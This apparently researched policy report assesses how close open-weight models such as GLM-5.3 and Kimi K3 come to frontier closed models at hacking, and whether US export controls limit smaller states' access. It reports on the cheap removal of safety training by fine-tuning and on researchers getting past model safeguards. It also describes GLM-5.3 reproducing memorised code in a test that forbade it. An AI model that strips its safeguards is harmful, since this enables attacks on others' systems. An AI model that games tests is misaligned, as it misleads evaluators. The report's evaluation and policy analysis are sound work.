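# Do Open-Weight AI Models Give Smaller States Frontier-Level Cyber Capability?

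## What are open-weight models, and what did the US government conclude about them in 2024?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests through a website or programming interface that the developer controls. Meta's Llama models made large open-weight systems common from 2023. Chinese companies, including Alibaba with its Qwen series and the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek, have since become the leading developers of such models. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* described Chinese labs as the worldwide default.

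Governments care about these releases partly because a model that is good at programming tends to be good at finding flaws in programs. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but people in Tehran or Jakarta can download strong models for free. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into, spy on or disable other people's computer systems. Do those downloads give states other than the United States and China a capability close to the best available? That depends first on what a state gets when a developer publishes a model's weights.

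To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and code through it and adjusts its weights until its predictions improve. For a Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek model, this takes a large cluster of specialised chips. Inference is the much smaller computation needed each time somebody uses the finished model. Anyone who downloads published weights gets the result of training and pays only for inference, though that can still be expensive. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency, evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the model on Nvidia's H200 and B200 data-centre chips, according to its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

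### What release makes irreversible

The US government discussed the consequences of publishing model weights at length in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy.

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot see how people use them, because users run the model on their own hardware and send no requests to the developer. In its comments to NTIA, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had caught and disrupted state hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had had the weights. NTIA also inferred from this case that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones exist.

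The developer also cannot take the model back. A hosting site can delete the file, but people who already have it can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a small set of examples. NTIA cited a demonstration on Llama 2-Chat 13B in which removing the safety training cost less than $200 and left the model's performance intact. A sturdier approach is to weaken the dangerous ability itself before publication. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced in October 2026 that it had done this to the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, according to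 AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It is unclear how long such a measure lasts. NTIA thought in 2024 that the technique might work but that nobody understood its effectiveness well. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had told the agency that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open biology model, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infects humans, which suggests that users may be able to restore an ability that a developer leaves out.

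### Three groups of states, two questions

"Smaller states" here means all states other than the great cyber powers. They fall into three groups, because their access to the alternatives differs.

US allies, such as Japan or Poland, can normally buy American chips and pay to use American closed models, but this access depends on the US government. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, it disabled both models for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

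Non-aligned middle powers, such as India or Brazil, have real technical and diplomatic capacity but no leading AI developer of their own. They can deal with both American and Chinese suppliers but have no guarantee from either.

Sanctioned states such as Iran and North Korea cannot lawfully buy American chips or AI services. Their operators can use a closed American model only by disguising who they are, and the provider may catch them. Open-weight models are the only strong foreign models they can run without anyone's permission.

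A smaller state can gain cyber uplift without getting closer to parity. Uplift is the increase in what an actor can do in cyber operations because it has an AI model, while parity means matching the strongest states. Suppose a small agency finds software flaws twice as fast with a downloaded model. If the US National Security Agency has the same model plus a better closed one, and now works four times as fast, the gap between them has grown. The United States and China can download everything that Iran can, so open release narrows the gap only where a model replaces something that the smaller state lacked and the larger one already had, such as a large skilled staff. Models also differ in ability. In a joint British and American test in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tasks, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3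 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A model at that level could be very useful to a state with few hackers and still leave it far from parity.

### The NTIA report of July 2024

Section 4.6 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to report on their risks and benefits and on the policy options. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and published the report on 30 July.

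The order limited the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One of the order's examples was powerful offensive hacking through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which means using software to find flaws in other software and write the code that breaks in through them. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, which is sensible because users can easily remove them.

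NTIA judged these models by marginal risk, meaning the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already create. It counted only risks that met three conditions.

1. It is greater with open weights than with a comparable closed model.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation.

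The last condition follows from the fact that a release cannot be undone, so a restriction works best on models that are not yet out. But it also means that every release raises the baseline for the next, so many small advances could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. NTIA did add that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe model just because another already exists.

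The method's results also depend on which state is being assessed. A French agency can already rent a strong closed model, so an open one mainly adds privacy and freedom from refusals. An Iranian agency has no lawful alternative, so the same release adds much more.

NTIA concluded that the marginal risk of open models for hacking "remains unclear". In *Public Safety*, the chapter that covers cyber operations, it raised concerns because modifying an open model takes far fewer resources than training one, and may be easier than getting round a closed model's safeguards. NTIA thought attackers might use open models to write phishing messages, generate malware, and find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically, and that the volume of attacks could overwhelm law enforcement. It expected fine-tuning to help most where an actor runs operations often enough to have good training data and has somewhere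 to experiment. Those conditions fit a state with an established cyber unit much better than a newcomer.

NTIA weighed this against the fact that hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years. Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for breaking into systems, was already free online. Open models might continue that trend, and some hackers might not bother to rebuild their methods around them. The agency expected the most significant near-term gain to be in phishing and other forms of deception. Its evidence of actual harm was limited to one case, in which Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login credentials.

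NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* expresses stronger concern about foreign states. "Countries of concern", the agency's term for adversaries, could build on American open models, spend the money they saved on talent or other technologies, and learn from the models' design how to train their own. They could also use the models for military and intelligence purposes, including on networks with poor connections, and the American developer would have no way of knowing. NTIA also warned that open weights could undercut the chip controls, which aim to slow the development of advanced models by limiting computing power, because a country that downloads a finished model can invest less in semiconductors and still have a model of similar quality. This argument is sound for training but weaker for inference, because the country still needs chips to run the model. NTIA conceded that it did not know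 how much open models added to foreign military research, and that the amount would differ by country.

NTIA's examples of borrowing were Chinese. The chapter describes non-aligned states mostly as potential customers and partners, and hardly ever as potential users of offensive capability. The report therefore does not directly address whether a middle power could use open weights to build its own cyber force.

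NTIA considered the benefits substantial. A hospital or a bank can use an open model without sending confidential data to a third party, and academics and start-ups can study and adapt models they could not afford to train. A model that finds vulnerabilities can also help the owner of a system fix them before attackers exploit them, and security teams need the same tools as attackers to imitate them realistically. NTIA hoped that American open models would draw other countries into an American technology ecosystem and strengthen ties with partners that support openness. It named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland. Developing countries with access to US models might also have less use for models from US adversaries.

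### "At this time"

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* considers three options: restrict the publication of weights, monitor the field while building the capacity to respond, or accept and even promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring and recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Restrictions would hinder safety research and might push talent and investment abroad, and some commenters thought they would violate the First Amendment. They also might not work, because the risks would persist if other countries capable of building such models kept publishing them.

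NTIA paired the qualifier "at this time" with a three-step programme. The government would collect evidence through audits, research and a portfolio of specific risks, each with its own indicators. It would then evaluate that evidence against thresholds fixed in advance. If an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government would restrict access to models or take some other measure, such as hardening the likely targets. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this.

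The plan centered on the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. (Researchers now usually call this the capability lag.) NTIA recognized that proof of danger might arrive only after a model's release, when it would be too late to restrict anything. Closed models could provide earlier warning by showing what open ones would soon be able to do. The report ends with a worked example of the decision process, a grid that plots the expertise a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help against the difficulty of buying the materials. A software exploit needs no materials, and the report has no equivalent grid for hacking.

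### What has dated, and whether the monitoring happened

Several of these judgments were based on what models could do in 2024. NTIA wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could not yet handle complex or open-ended work. Agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which undermines the expectation that phishing would be the main gain for attackers. Commenters' estimates of the lag in 2024 were largely guesswork. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta said that no general estimate was possible.

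The geopolitical chapter is the most outdated part of NTIA's report. NTIA assumed that the leading open models were American, so the United States could choose whether to share its advantage or guard it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted. The foreign releases NTIA warned about are now normal, and a US ban on publishing weights would not affect most of the models that smaller states download.

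The government has done some of this monitoring. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but NIST's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, survived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since tested several Chinese open-weight models, including models from DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3. CAISI tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records a direct test of the model's ability to write working exploits for known vulnerabilities. CAISI also estimates that the best Chinese models are about eight months behind the best American ones.

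The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration reportedly plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November 2026 the centre opened a draft guide to measuring uplift for public comment (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the government's new term for AI.

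The later steps of the cycle are harder to find. NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reports scores, costs and a lag but sets no threshold that would trigger a response. Coverage is also uneven. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt from the voluntary federal review of new frontier models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two models, both closed. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had urged NTIA in 2024 to hold off until the marginal risks were better understood. It was still pressing Congress to preserve access to open weights in December 2026, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

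## How close do open-weight models come to the best closed models at hacking?

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It gave GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro the same tests it gives closed models, then looked for the closed models with the most similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months between release dates, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

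### Short tasks and a long attack

The study had two parts. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels: 18 that a technical person with little security experience can usually solve, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

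GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

The other part used cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out an entire attack alone. The one range AISI reports in detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The upper figure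 of seven months therefore applies to the best open model, and V4-Pro's lag on this range is longer.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters for a state with some skilled staff, because a human operator could repair the plan.

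The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' listed prices, a full range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus run costs as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs, though V4-Pro gets less far in each. These prices are only a rough guide to what a government would pay, because it would have to host the model itself if it wanted secrecy.

CAISI, the US testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a complete exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model Anthropic announced two months before GLM-5.2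 came out, scored 57.2%.

The lag is the time since closed models were at an open model's current level, so it doesn't measure how much better the best closed models are now. Those models had just improved sharply. AISI counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing, and it warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

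### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 took the lead among open models in July but did not repeat the jump. In the joint British and American test, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. NIST concluded from this that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody directs it and gives it initial access.

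Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24% in the same round of testing, but the score gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It gave only selected security partners access for the first two weeks, holding back the weights while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base of roughly 700 billion parameters as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes all the gains to further training.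 A developer of open-weight models can evidently make a model much better at hacking in two months without repeating the most expensive stage of training.

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen give these figures from the company:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
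|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (find a security flaw and confirm that it is real) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turn a flaw into a working attack) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. It also gained less from extra time. In the last four hours of the timed test, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 tasks, while Mythos 5 completed another 66.

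Outside testers broadly confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement. On 17 September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That is consistent with the ExploitBench score Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, which is more than double the score CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2.

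Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic went further in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared the model to Mythos Preview, which they describe as the first AI that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public so that defenders could use it first, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models of similar ability "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes GLM-5.3's result as near Mythos Preview's rather than equal to it. GLM-5.3's safeguards do little to limit its use for hacking, since Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and users can remove them. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest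 in this argument, but CAISI and the Japanese institute do not, and their findings support the same conclusion.

In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier.

Epoch AI also tested the model on software that people use. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) imitated an unsophisticated attacker who has only the information public on the day of a Firefox release. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per release in an offline environment. It produced working exploits for all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 of computing each. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building the environment,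 and a newcomer would have to pay some of that too. Spending a similar sum on Google Chrome produced no working exploits, but Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or better open models.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each test measures. Open models look best at finding flaws. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the security company Semgrep and the *Wall Street Journal* put GLM-5.2, soon after its release, in roughly the same range as Mythos at targeted bug-finding. Yet on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. An attacker has to both find flaws and exploit them, and usually has to move through a network afterwards, so bug-finding results alone make open models look closer than they are for offensive purposes. Epoch AI built its cyber index from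 about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit construction, which may partly explain why it shows open models lagging further behind than AISI's figure for narrow tasks does.

Estimates of the lag also differ because closed models improve in jumps, and evaluators can choose different models to count from. Suppose that GLM-5.3 is better than Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, from April. In August, the lag is six months if an evaluator counts from the last closed model that GLM-5.3 beat, but four months if they count from the first one that was better. Anthropic's "near Mythos Preview" and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months could therefore describe about the same level of capability.

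Evaluators disagree on whether open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, well below its cyber figure. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, whose overall ability matched a closed model six months older and whose hacking matched one four months older. The two organisations use different benchmarks and combine them differently. Those choices could probably produce a difference of two or three months between their estimates, so it would be unwise to read a trend into it.

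### Where Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek stand

The developers that first made open weights common no longer have the best open hacking models. AISI chose to test GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because it considered them the candidates for the lead, and it left out every Llama and Qwen model. This suggests that the testers expected stronger results from other developers, though it doesn't measure how good Llama and Qwen are. No later evaluation described here ranks a Llama or Qwen model first. DeepSeek is still competitive on short tasks but has fallen behind Z.ai and Moonshot. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, CAISI estimated the score of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 32%, compared with 39.3% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

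The ranking may already have changed again. Moonshot AI promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Based on early benchmark results, Ament and colleagues thought the model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they tested, despite Moonshot's limits on its hacking.

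### What a lag of some months means in practice

AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that the task length leading models can handle with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If task length doubles every *d* months and an open model is *L* months behind, the leader can handle tasks roughly 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long.

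- With a lag of 4 months, 2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8.
- With a lag of 7 months, 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8.

So if the best open model can manage tasks that take an expert an hour, the best closed model can manage tasks that take the expert about 1 hour 50 minutes in the first case and 2 hours 50 minutes in the second.

The calculation assumes that the trend held for the whole period of the lag, which is doubtful. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 8 months, which would lower the ratios to 1.4 and 1.8. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicts, and AISI does not know whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. If progress has sped up, a seven-month lag now means a bigger gap in capability than it did a year ago. The leading closed models have kept improving. In November 2026 OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed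 vulnerabilities in Firefox and written 948 working exploits that raise an attacker's privileges on Linux, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities "Critical" under its own safety framework.

A ratio of two or three may also understate the difference when an attack yields nothing until the end. For example, a model that stalls at step 11 of 32 in a data theft may not have stolen any data.

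### How far to trust the tests

The ranges are easier than real networks. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and the designers deliberately included a route to the goal. These conditions inflate every model's results, but they may inflate those of cheap, unreliable models most. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs. Failed runs on a range only use up computing, whereas the first failure on a defended network might alert the owner.

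Most of the numbers also come from few models and few runs. AISI's estimate of the lag is based on two open models. CAISI's overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone, so NIST gives it a wider margin of error than the others. A model that succeeds in one of ten runs could have a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

Testers may have slightly underrated the open models because they did not do everything they could to maximize the models' performance, as AISI says of its own study. The American testers ran US closed models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. That comparison is sensible for judging parity, which depends on the best model a US agency might have. It is less fair to open models for judging uplift, because an Iranian operator who got hold of an American account would face those safeguards.

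Test results can also be hard to interpret because models have sometimes memorised material that reveals the answers. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that this was the firm's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. A model that has memorised the original code can find such flaws by spotting what has changed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. That test did not forbid using memorised code,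 but GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced memorised code in another test that did.

This casts doubt especially on bug-finding scores, where open models appear to have caught up. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the comparison between open and closed models may be less distorted than the absolute scores. Memory is also less likely to explain the Firefox result. Z.ai had finished GLM-5.3 before Mozilla shipped any of the six releases, so the model is unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

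## Can export controls keep this capability from smaller states?

A state that wants to hack with GLM-5.3 needs the weights, which anyone can download, and chips to run them on. Since 2022 the United States has mostly tried to control the chips.

### Chip controls, from China to the whole world

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It wanted to stop certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from developing advanced AI themselves, according to the background section of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

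In October 2023 BIS extended the requirement to most states in three of its country groups. Group D:5 consists of states under US arms embargoes, such as Iran, North Korea, Venezuela, Cambodia and Zimbabwe. Groups D:1 and D:4 also contain states on good terms with Washington. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Armenia, Azerbaijan and Bahrain. BIS also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, which made it harder for Chinese firms to buy through foreign subsidiaries. India and Brazil were in none of these groups and could still buy without a licence.

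The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have changed that. BIS proposed to require a licence for advanced chips going to any country, on the grounds that exports even to an ally with good export controls carry some risk of theft or diversion. It named support for "powerful offensive cyber operations" among the dangers of advanced models. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries:

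- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, France, South Korea and Taiwan, which faced the fewest limits.
- Tier 3 was Macau and the D:5 countries, which remained largely cut off.
- Tier 2 was everyone else. It included India and Brazil, but also Poland and Israel, which are missing from the Tier 1 list that Perkins Coie gives.

Each Tier 2 country had a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The cap equalled roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and a country could double it by making certain commitments to the US government. Under an exception for small orders, a recipient outside the D:5 countries and Macau could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. *New BIS License Type C75* describes that amount as well below what training the most advanced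 models requires.

The rule also created the first US export classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and excluded any model whose weights were public. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this left most open AI development outside the controls. The exclusion makes legal sense, because a licence requirement cannot keep a public file from anyone. But it also let developers exempt a model from the control by publishing its weights.

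### What applies in late 2026

Exporters never had to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Officials said it had "stifled American innovation" and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Legally, the announcement was only a decision not to enforce the rule. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore it and promised a formal notice and a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

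This left middle powers under the older controls. Brazil and India still need no licence for most purchases, but Gulf states such as Bahrain need one. The US government is also promoting sales. In a Federal Register (2026) notice, the Commerce Department invited companies to submit proposals between April and June 2026 for an American AI Exports Program.

It is now easier in principle to export an Nvidia H200 to China than to other states under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as Cambodia. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, officials consider applications to send China chips of the H200 class case by case. A supplier may ship China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to US customers. Applications for the other D:5 countries still face a presumption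 of denial.

Rented computing is harder to control than hardware. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2025 it warned providers that they might be abetting a violation if a customer trained a controlled model on their chips, but a customer who only runs a published model is not training or exporting a controlled one. The January 2026 rule goes further for data centres in China that receive American chips. The data centres have to screen their remote users, and the exporter has to list any who are in Iran, North Korea, Russia and several other states. A Brazilian agency could therefore rent computing directly, while an Iranian agency would need a front company or a provider that ignores US rules.

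### How many chips does a state need?

Controls designed around training do much less to limit use. Developers can store each of a model's parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. At that size, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, slightly smaller than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, take up 1,400 gigabytes (GB). They just fit on ten H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,410 GB in total.

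Ten chips would not be enough in practice, because a model also needs working memory to keep track of the text it is processing. The amount grows with the length of each task and the number of tasks running at once. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers. The table compares that with what a model of GLM-5.3's size needs.

| | About 700 billion parameters (GLM-5.3) | 2.8 trillion parameters |
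|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits each | 350 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Chips needed to hold the weights alone | 3 | 10 |
| Chips in whole servers | 8 | 16 |
| Memory left for working | 778 GB | 856 GB |
| Share of the annual small-order exception | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The last row uses the Diffusion rule's conversion of 50,000 chips to 790 million TPP, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. At that rate, the small-order exception allowed about 1,700 chips per recipient per year, enough to run more than 100 copies of the larger model. So even the strictest chip rule the United States has written would have let one agency in India or Brazil set up a substantial hacking operation without a licence.

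The exception did not apply to Iran or North Korea, but eight or sixteen chips is a small number to smuggle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), an academic paper with the same main title as the LessWrong essay, cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Assuming a price of $40,000 per chip, that is 4,000 chips, enough for 250 pairs of eight-chip servers.

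### What chip controls still do

The controls still limit how many copies of a model a state can run. An operator with 50,000 chips could run about 3,000 copies of the larger model, and one with 16 chips could run one. An agency that wants to break into a particular ministry's network needs few copies, since one can work for weeks and handle several tasks at once. Searching thousands of programs for flaws takes many more, so the largest states would have the advantage there. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance, China has about 15%, and all other countries share roughly a tenth.

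The controls also affect smaller states through their suppliers. If a chip shortage delays Z.ai and Moonshot, it also delays everyone who depends on their releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, but that Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the controls backfired, because the gap narrowed over three years of tightening and the restrictions pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. They also report that once Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, to create demand for Chinese chips. As evidence of the success of Chinese open models, they cite a share of about 61% of usage among the top models on the routing service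 OpenRouter, but that share reflects price as well as ability. The narrowing gap also does not show that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them.

Export controls probably add some months to the capability lag, but how many is unknown. The controls may also be becoming less effective, since Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without another full training run.

### The June 2026 directive

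The Commerce Department tried to control models directly with its order of 12 June 2026, which restricted foreigners' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order led Anthropic to switch both models off worldwide three days after releasing them.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Reports also cited fears that a China-linked group might use the method, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that these reports rely on anonymous sources. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

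The legal basis was shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet it applied to nearly all foreigners. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

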